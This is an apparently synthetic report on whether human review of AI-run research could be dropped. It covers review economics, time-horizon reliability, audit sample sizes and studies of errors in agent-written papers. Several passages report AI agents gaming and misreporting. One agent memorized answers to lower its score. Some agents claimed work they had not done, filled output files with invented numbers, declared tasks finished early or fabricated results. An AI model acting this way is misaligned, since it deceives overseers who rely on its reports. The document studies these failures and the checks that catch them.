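# When Could Human Review Be Removed from AI Research? Reliability, Automated Checking and the Labor of Verification

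## What do people check in an AI research loop?

Research on artificial intelligence consists largely of computer experiments. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, writes code to implement it, runs the code and compares the result with earlier ones. AI systems now do much of this work. They write most of the code at some leading companies, run experiments unattended and draft reports of the results. People still read a good deal of this output before anyone relies on it. Whether they could stop depends on how often the AI systems make mistakes and whether something cheaper than a person can catch the mistakes that matter.

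A *research loop* is the cycle of proposing an idea, implementing it, running it, scoring it, deciding whether to keep it, and reporting it. A *checker* is whatever decides whether to accept an output. It can be a person, another model, a suite of software tests, or the small program at the core of a proof assistant (software that verifies mathematical proofs step by step). A good checker catches a large share of real errors (its *detection rate*) and seldom rejects a sound output (a *false alarm*).

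### One turn of the loop

*Autoresearch* (2026) shows the steps on a small scale. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, took a working program that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor and let a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) improve it overnight. The data handling and scoring code are in prepare.py, which stays fixed. The model and its training procedure are in train.py, about 630 lines of code, any of which the agent may rewrite. A human writes the agent's instructions in plain English in program.md.

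Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes. The scoring code then measures how well the model predicts text set aside for testing. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of that text. If the score falls, the agent keeps its change and builds on it; otherwise it discards the change. The agent runs about a hundred experiments a night. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that in Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

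Things can go wrong from the proposal onward. An agent may propose a useless idea, but here testing it takes only five minutes and the score shows that it doesn't work, so nobody needs to read proposals in advance. The score doesn't measure novelty, since an idea copied from an old paper scores as well as a new one, so anyone who wants to claim a discovery has to search the literature. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that only 38% had a reported method for checking novelty.

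When the agent turns the idea into code and runs it, the most common failures are also the most harmless. The program crashes with an error message and no score, and the agent moves on. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch* describes one user's overnight run in which 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. The run still produced useful results without anyone stepping in.

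A *silent error* is a mistake that leaves the output looking finished and produces no error message. Suppose the agent means to add a warm-up phase, in which the training steps start small and grow, but a misplaced line leaves the phase out. Training finishes, the score does not improve, and the agent discards a good idea that it never tried. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces the record of a run with 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, and comments that the rest were "correctly discarded". But the record shows only that the score failed to improve with the code as written, not that the ideas were bad. A bug can also improve the score, in which case the gain is real but the explanation in the log is false. The false explanation matters little to someone who only wants a faster training program, but a lot to someone who wants to know why the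 program got faster.

People also check the scoring. The *harness* is the code that runs a candidate and computes its score. Karpathy froze the scoring part so that the agent could not tamper with it, but freezing a file also preserves any mistake in it. The score is also a *proxy metric*, the measurable number that a loop optimizes in place of what its owners want. For example, one change in the Garry's List record halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, with the note "more steps". Smaller batches fit more updates into five minutes. A five-minute score cannot show whether they would also help in a training run that lasts weeks, and nothing inside the loop would prompt anyone to check.

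Sometimes the agents themselves spot a fault in the scoring. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran the same kind of loop on a practical task, matching noisy transcripts of Quran recitation to the right verses, with 258 recordings and a fixed answer key. Two different coding agents independently flagged one entry in the key as probably wrong. They could not repair it, because the protocol let them edit only their own solution, and the researchers corrected the entry after the experiments had ended. Noticing did not help much here without somebody who had the authority to act. (One of the two agents also lowered its error score by memorizing answers, a case of *reward hacking*: raising the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.)

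The loop decides mechanically whether to keep a change. Training involves randomness, so among hundreds of attempts a few will score better by chance. The text used to decide which changes to keep is the loop's *selection set*. Detecting changes that were kept by luck requires repeating the run or testing on a *held-out set*, whose items never influence the choice. Karpathy's instructions for the loop describe neither check, though his later trial on a larger model partly served the same purpose.

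The final report in *autoresearch* is a log. More ambitious systems write whole papers, and Ding and colleagues warn that a claim in these papers may rest on a weak baseline, an invented citation or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. A careful reader could catch some of these problems with the right materials. Of the 24 systems, 83% have public code, but only 38% provide the random seeds or execution records that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

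### Three jobs under one name

People who review work in an AI research loop do three jobs at once. They look for errors, judge whether the result answers the intended question, and authorize the next step, which may be merging the code, publishing the claim or devoting more computing power to the idea.

These jobs can be separated in practice. In Karpathy's loop, most error-finding relies on crashes and scores. Karpathy judged relevance himself, by choosing the metric beforehand and trying the 20 changes on a larger model afterwards. He gave authorization once, in advance, when he started the agent and left it alone.

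Software engineers divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* is a guide to reviewing pull requests, which are changes that a programmer or an agent proposes to a shared body of code. Every pull request goes through the same automated checks for defects. Engineers then decide whether the change carries out the plan and whether its risk is worth taking.

Work can be free of errors and still be irrelevant to the problem that matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week.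 The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Checking for bugs would not have revealed this, since the experiment could have had none. Someone had to ask whether success on the small problem meant success on the one that mattered.

Authorization is a separate check because it depends on consequences and responsibility as well as correctness. The person with the right to approve a change need not be the person who finds the bugs in it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton writes that an internal AI agent merges more than half of the company's code, while human engineers concentrate on directing, setting intent and "owning final approval".

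Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, notes that review also spreads understanding of the code across a team. This affects every check, even though it isn't itself a check on any particular output, because a person who no longer knows how the parts fit together will have trouble judging a change to one of them. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has already given up some of this understanding. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody there keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

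### What it would mean to remove people

A *review gate* is a point where work stops until a person approves it. Removing humans from a loop means removing these gates, so no output waits for a person before something else uses it. People can still be involved without holding up the next experiment. They may choose the goal, read the logs the next morning, undo a bad change, or draw an *audit sample*, a random subset of outputs that a person checks closely to estimate the error rate of the rest.

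By this definition, Karpathy's inner loop has already removed humans, since each kept change becomes the starting point for the next experiment without anyone's approval. The step from the small model to the larger one still depended on Karpathy, but he expects that to change too. According to Kahn, Karpathy foresees a larger version at the leading laboratories, in which swarms of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger scales, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

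Human review could be removed from the research loop in three ways. One is for output to become so reliable that checking it is not worth the effort. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. About one session in four still failed or needed correction. The success rate is also harder to interpret because another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

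That judge is an example of another route, in which AI checks its own work or the work of other AI. The checker may be a different model or the same model without the task's history. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader with a written rubric raised the success rate by up to 10 points. One concern is that a model will miss the same problems when reviewing work as when writing it. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer went through 51 cases in which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is too many to dismiss, although the logs come from one person and can't be used to count the bugs that both models missed.

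The remaining option is an external check that takes little effort to run and does not depend on any model's opinion. Osmani recommends three kinds of software test. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would, for instance by adding an item to a shopping cart and paying for it. A property test checks a rule that must always hold, such as that decoding an encoded message returns the original, by trying thousands of generated inputs in search of a counterexample. A differential test feeds the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and compares the results. Osmani writes that such checks let a person supervise dozens or hundreds of agents at a time, rather than only one or two.

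Ding and colleagues rank checkers by how much their verdicts prove. They put formal proof checkers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, and place human judgment in the bottom band with model opinion. Where a proof checker applies, replacing a human reader with it may well improve rigor as well as save work.

An external check can find errors only in what someone designed it to test. Osmani notes that code can pass its unit tests, which examine small pieces of a program in isolation, and still break the intended feature, because neither the agent nor the test captures the full task. Tests that are easy to run can therefore replace much of the human work of finding errors, but much less of the work of judging relevance. A passing result counts as authorization only if the loop's owners decided beforehand that it would.

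### Where practice stands

The best public figures are about code, and most come from Anthropic. The company reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

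An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic went back over past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This is not a general detection rate, because these bugs had already slipped past earlier checks and were presumably harder to find than the average bug. Catching a third of them is a real gain, though about two thirds would still have gone through. A study of known bugs also can't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

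Wang reports that by October Claude was writing about 90% of the code of Claude Code. (This figure covers one product, so it is not evidence of a rise from the company-wide 80%.) Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change afresh. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security flaws. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes in the lowest risk tier need no human approval, though some parts of the code always require it. The team's stated goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author.

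From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging evidence for the approach, but a team reverts only the mistakes that somebody notices. People tend to notice a serious fault in a widely used product, whereas a wrong conclusion from an experiment may go unnoticed for a long time. A low revert rate would therefore be much weaker evidence about research results than about product code.

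Other companies report similar arrangements. OpenAI's AI reviewer reads every pull request inside the company, and 52.7% of its comments led authors to change their code, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). The rest may be false alarms or good advice that authors ignored. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that 80% of reactions from OpenAI's developers were positive, but also notes a risk that they come to rely on the tool too much. At Meta, an automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use, with a production incident rate one-fiftieth that of human-reviewed code, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). However, the system screens changes for risk, and people presumably review the harder ones, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

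In November 2026 Anthropic began offering this kind of automation to customers through its Claude Ship service. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the service lets agents review, fix and even approve changes. Anthropic warns that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

There is less evidence that research systems can work without a person than there is for coding tools. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that close the whole loop without one. In seven, the closed loop is only mechanical re-running, and for an eighth, the only evidence is its authors' own claim. The ninth is the only one with an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

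## How reliable must the output be before review stops paying?

Reviewing an output is worth the trouble when the losses it can be expected to prevent exceed what it costs. Let p be the error rate (the share of outputs with an error that matters), d the reviewer's detection rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of reviewing one output. A review catches an error with probability p × d and saves L each time, so it pays when

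p × d × L > c.

The cost c includes false alarms as well as the reviewer's time. Suppose an hour-long review costs $150, and the reviewer wrongly sends back 5% of sound outputs, each of which costs $1,000 to redo. The false alarms add nearly $50 per output, which brings the cost of a review to about $200.

If a review costs $200, 5% of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, then 100 reviews cost $20,000 and catch three errors. Review is worthwhile if each of those errors would have cost more than about $6,700. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, catching three errors takes 1,000 reviews and $200,000, so the break-even loss rises to about $67,000 per error.

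No single error rate marks the point where review becomes unnecessary, because the threshold, c / (d × L), depends on what a mistake costs. With the same reviewer as before:

| Loss from one undetected error | Error rate below which a $200 review stops paying |
|---|---|
| $100 | Review never pays, even if every output is wrong |
| $1,000 | 33% |
| $10,000 | 3.3% |
| $100,000 | 0.33% |
| $1 million | 0.033% |

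Karpathy's inner loop belongs in the top row. A bad experiment there wastes only five minutes of computing, so paying a person to check every experiment would cost more than all the mistakes combined.

As models improve, their obvious mistakes probably disappear first, so the reviewer's detection rate d may fall along with the error rate p. False alarms may not become rarer. With a 0.5% error rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs and catches three of the five errors also raises about 50 mistaken objections, so 94% of the objections are wrong.

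Cheap automated checks can also make human review stop paying, even if the model that does the work doesn't improve. An AI reviewer that costs $2 and catches only 30% of errors still pays for itself at a 0.5% error rate if a mistake costs more than about $1,300. Automated checks also leave fewer errors for a person to find. If they halve the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the cost per mistake at which a later human review breaks even doubles to about $13,300, even if the person is just as good at finding the remaining errors.

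A reviewer's wage understates c when reviewers are scarce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on optimization theory and physical science, and within weeks had drafts and proofs that would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. When reviewers have a backlog, reading one result means leaving another unread, so c is the value of reading that other result.

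### How errors compound over long tasks

An output's error rate depends heavily on how much work goes into it. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and any failure ruins the result, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. To get the whole task right 99% of the time, the agent can fail on only about one step in 10,000.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurements of how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. These horizons measure task difficulty rather than the agents' working time, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

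METR (2026) describes the calculation. Models attempt about 230 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks several times each, and an S-shaped curve is fitted to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This length is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

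The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour.

These numbers are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

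### The constant-hazard model

Someone deciding whether to drop review usually needs to know about success rates well above 80%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing (the *hazard*) in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

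In this model, the horizon for a success rate s is ln(s) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 12-hour horizon | With a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 3.9 hours | 13 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 1.8 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1.45% | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1 minute | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that can complete a week-long task half the time could thus complete a task of about half an hour 99% of the time. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by ten. Ord estimated that recovering the lost length would take about two years for each nine if horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, it would take one year.

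The constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. It predicts that a 50% horizon will be about three times as long as an 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which is within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found ratios of four to six. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about eleven.

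Part of the discrepancy arises because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, making the ratio between them roughly four.

At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 10 minutes. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to the same level gives about 15 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

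A 99.9% horizon may not exist. One of the alternative curves METR tried caps success at 99.5% even on the easiest tasks, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If there is a cap near that level, dividing work into smaller pieces will not reduce the error rate of each piece below about 1 in 200.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord noticed that people do better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Gus Hamilton's later analysis suggested that the hazard declines for AI agents too, though less than for humans, and in 2026 Ord accepted that it probably does.

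Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks, the easy ones, and one hour on the other half, the hard ones. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict about 4% at ten hours, so the hazard seems to fall as the work goes on. But the hazard is constant within each kind of task, and the average seems to fall only because the agent fails most hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy tasks among the longer successes.

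Tasks of the same length do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures cluster in recognizable kinds of task, people can review only those. This pattern also makes running an agent again a poor check on its work, since on many tasks it will fail every time.

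Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work done alone. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. A second model showed an even larger drop at greater lengths. Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research, but the results suggest that multiplying success rates from short jobs may overestimate the reliability of a long one.

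Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises from tasks that take humans 2 minutes to those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

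The constant-hazard model is still a useful rule of thumb. It correctly predicts that systems are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks, but its estimate of the task length at 99% reliability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

METR's figures differ from the p in the break-even formula in two more ways. First, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while research is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The second difference works in the opposite direction, because some failed tasks are crashes, which can be found without a reviewer.

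### How could anyone show that the error rate is low enough?

Benchmarks cannot show whether a company's own system is reliable enough, so the company would have to audit that system's output. Finding no errors in a sample of about 3,000 outputs would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 output in 1,000 contains an error. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs would be 0.999^n, which drops to 5% when n is just under 3,000. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n trials with no errors.

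Showing that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without an error, or about 4,700 if the sample contains one. A system whose true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the target, has only a 37% chance of producing 3,000 outputs without an error. At an hour per output, checking 3,000 takes one person about a year and a half, and the result applies only to the model and the kinds of task in the sample. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the evidence could be out of date before the audit ended.

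Auditors who miss errors also make the system look more reliable than it is. If they catch 60% of errors, 3,000 clean outputs show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 600, and the company needs 5,000 to reach its target. To make this correction, the company has to know what share of errors its auditors catch. It could plant known errors and count how many the auditors find, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the auditors never notice a certain type of error, checking more outputs won't reveal it.

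Missed errors matter less for the narrower question of whether an existing review is worth its cost. That depends on p × d, the rate at which reviewers catch errors, which a company that already reviews everything can find in its records. Review stops paying when this rate falls below c / L. By the rule of three, 3L / c reviews that catch no errors are enough to show that the rate is below that threshold. At $200 a review, that means 150 reviews if an error costs $10,000, and 15,000 if it costs $1 million. The company would still not know whether its output was good or its reviewers were poor, and a better reviewer might be worth paying for.

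If an error costs $1 billion, the same rule requires 15 million clean reviews. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 copies running in parallel would need more than a century to run that long in total. Combining several independently written programs does not avoid this testing. Their failure rates can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that they do takes as much testing as the original problem. The same objection applies to combining several AI reviewers that each miss a few errors.

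Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect record. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should expect only about a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean outputs give about even odds that the next 3,000 will all be clean. A feasible amount of testing could convince the observer that failures are one in a billion only if the observer already believed something close to that. Littlewood and Strigini judged that other evidence, such as a careful development process or success with earlier products, could not fill so large a gap.

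Most outputs of a research loop need far less reliability than this, and a few hundred or a few thousand records can justify ending the review of those outputs. The limits of testing matter for the few decisions where one mistake could be extremely expensive.

### Near-zero error, or no worse than today?

People may judge whether AI output is reliable enough by an absolute or a relative standard. The absolute standard requires errors to be close to zero, while the relative standard requires the unreviewed AI process to make no more errors than the present process does with human reviewers.

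The relative standard is easier to meet because the present process also lets errors through. If people make errors in 5% of outputs, and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, 2% of the final outputs are still wrong. An AI system with a 2% error rate could replace both the people and their reviewers without making the results worse. Requiring near-zero error would mean rejecting a system that is just as accurate as the present process and probably much cheaper.

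But even if an AI system matches the old process, having people review its output may still save more than it costs. If an undetected error costs $100,000, a $200 review of work with a 2% error rate prevents $1,200 in losses on average, so the company should keep it. If an error costs $1,000, the same review prevents only $12 in losses and wouldn't be worth doing even if the AI system were several times less accurate than the old process. The relative standard only shows whether the company would be worse off than before, so the company also needs the break-even formula to work out whether review is worth its cost.

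Relative reliability also takes a lot of work to demonstrate. If both processes have a true error rate of 2%, the company needs about 2,400 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI process is no more than one percentage point worse. The two sets of outputs must also be of comparable difficulty, which was the problem with Meta's comparison of incident rates for automated and human-reviewed code.

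Matching the human error rate may also be the wrong target when the volume of work changes. If agents produce 50 times as many results as the people they replace, the same 2% error rate yields 50 times as many wrong results, and later experiments may build on any of them. To keep the number of wrong results the same as before, the company would need an error rate of 0.04%, and it would take about 7,500 audits that found no errors to show that it had reached that rate.

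## How often is AI-produced research wrong, and how visible are the errors?

Auditors found serious problems in more than 80% of the research papers that unsupervised AI agents wrote in one recent test, and in 28% in another. Most of the individual numbers in the papers were right. The tests differed in who judged the papers, what counted as an error and which models produced the papers, so no single error rate applies to all of them.

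### Error rates for whole papers

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is a benchmark built with scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories. Each scientist contributed an unpublished idea for following up earlier work, along with conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from plasma physics to machine learning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted as judge and checked each paper against the agent's code and files. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

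The 84% failure rate is partly due to a strict rule, because a paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's verdicts and counted failures on 20% of the individual criteria. Most came from mismatches between the write-up and the work, such as an agent reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320, or ten repetitions when it ran nine. Very few came from overt cheating, such as typing a desired result into the code.

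The rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, so it had judged its own papers. But both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favoritism is unlikely to explain their lead.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier deployment in which human experts found fewer problems. The system, FARS (Fully Automated Research System), chose topics in AI research, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteer reviewers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. They had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They recorded a formal integrity violation in 17% of reviews, affecting 28% of the papers. The share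 of reviews rises to 44% if it includes those that described problems without recording a violation.

These reviewers probably missed some violations. Papers had two reviewers on average, but the 47 reports of violations covered 39 papers, so more than one reviewer reported a violation in at most eight papers. Either the reviewers disagreed about what counts as a violation, or they often overlooked violations that another reviewer noticed.

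The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as analyzing data, planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the output by hand against the standard they apply to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that an employee who handed in work at 65% would have to revise it. They had also removed the task of making basic charts because the earlier Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the test leaves out some of the work that needs the least review.

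Gusev and Bernal Neira give the most favorable report. Their agent swarms, which mostly used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, produced material for 45 potential papers. As of September 2026, the researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they had months of reviewing left. They caution that this does not show how much of the rest is sound. The swarms also had two advantages. Nearly all the results were theoretical, some with computer-checked proofs. An agent with no memory of the work had also reviewed each result, so the researchers were checking what remained after that review.

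The swarms made major errors, but other agents found and corrected every known one before a person looked. In one case, agents built a program to compute lower bounds for optimization problems, along with certificates that a separate program could check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the checker and reran it on the old records, and only 188 bounds passed. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the original certificates had not proved them.

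### Four degrees of visibility

Crashes are the easiest errors to notice, but an agent can hide a crash by making up the output. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, some agents wrote a plausible simulation that failed or ran too slowly. They then filled the output files with numbers from a simpler formula, or with numbers they typed in directly, although they had been told not to. The files had the right format, so a check for complete output alone would have passed them.

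An agent's statement that it has finished a task is also weak evidence that it has. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for computational biology, includes declaring a task complete before the work is done among its standard failure types. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a paper whose code crashed when the auditing system reran it, although the baseline comparison was sensible, the conclusions were reasonable, and nothing in the text revealed the problem.

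Wrong numbers are harder to notice because someone has to compare them with the data. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 revise papers based on ten real research projects. The models added or changed 1,192 numbers. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 then checked a random 300 of them, and both marked the same 13 as wrong, about 4%. A person recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand, including all the doubtful ones, and found 16 errors, which raises the estimate to about 5% of the 300.

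Most of the mistakes were small. One agent rounded 15.04 up to 15.1. Another reported a difference of 48 cases out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24. But each draft had about 30 new or changed numbers, so even a 4% error rate meant more than one wrong number per draft on average.

A computer can catch most of these errors if the agent explains where each number came from. PaperAnchor has the agent write a few lines of code that recompute each number from the raw data. It runs this code after every edit and alerts the agent if the result does not round to the printed number. It caught 14 of the 16 errors that the person found, but also flagged about 12% of the correct numbers. In the two errors it missed, the agent's code computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one case, it counted 14 data series when two were only variants of others.

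The check worked only when it ran automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Sonnet 5.5 revise the papers. An average of 3.1 errors per paper remained without the check, 3.0 when the agent could choose whether to run it, and none when it ran after every edit. An AI reviewer's score was a poor substitute for the check. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than 90% of the AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

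Some wrong numbers are fabrications rather than mistakes. FabScore, a method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), has an AI agent check each reported result in a finished paper against the project's files, running the code where necessary. *VeriLoop* (2026) reports that 86% of the fabricated results FabScore found contradicted the logs of the agent that did the research. Checking those logs would have caught most of them.

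A real number attached to the wrong claim is harder to catch, because the number does appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers by hand in 18 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*. Of 211 reported results, 158 had the right source, 47 came from the wrong place and six had no source in the files. After correcting for oversampling of easily traced numbers, they estimated that about 80% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place. Their figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results were unsupported.

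One agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. Another reported 1.57 as a measure of how much a quantum circuit had grown, but the number came from a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. Searching the files for the printed number caught few such errors, accepting 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also looks at context. It finds every stored value that rounds to the printed number, then compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that label the stored value (E):

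score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The score is high when the two sets share many words and few are left over. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered numbers. It certifies the original number only if that number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about 23% of all results, and most of the rest also had the right source. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Using both would leave fewer numbers for a person to check, but neither could replace that person on its own.

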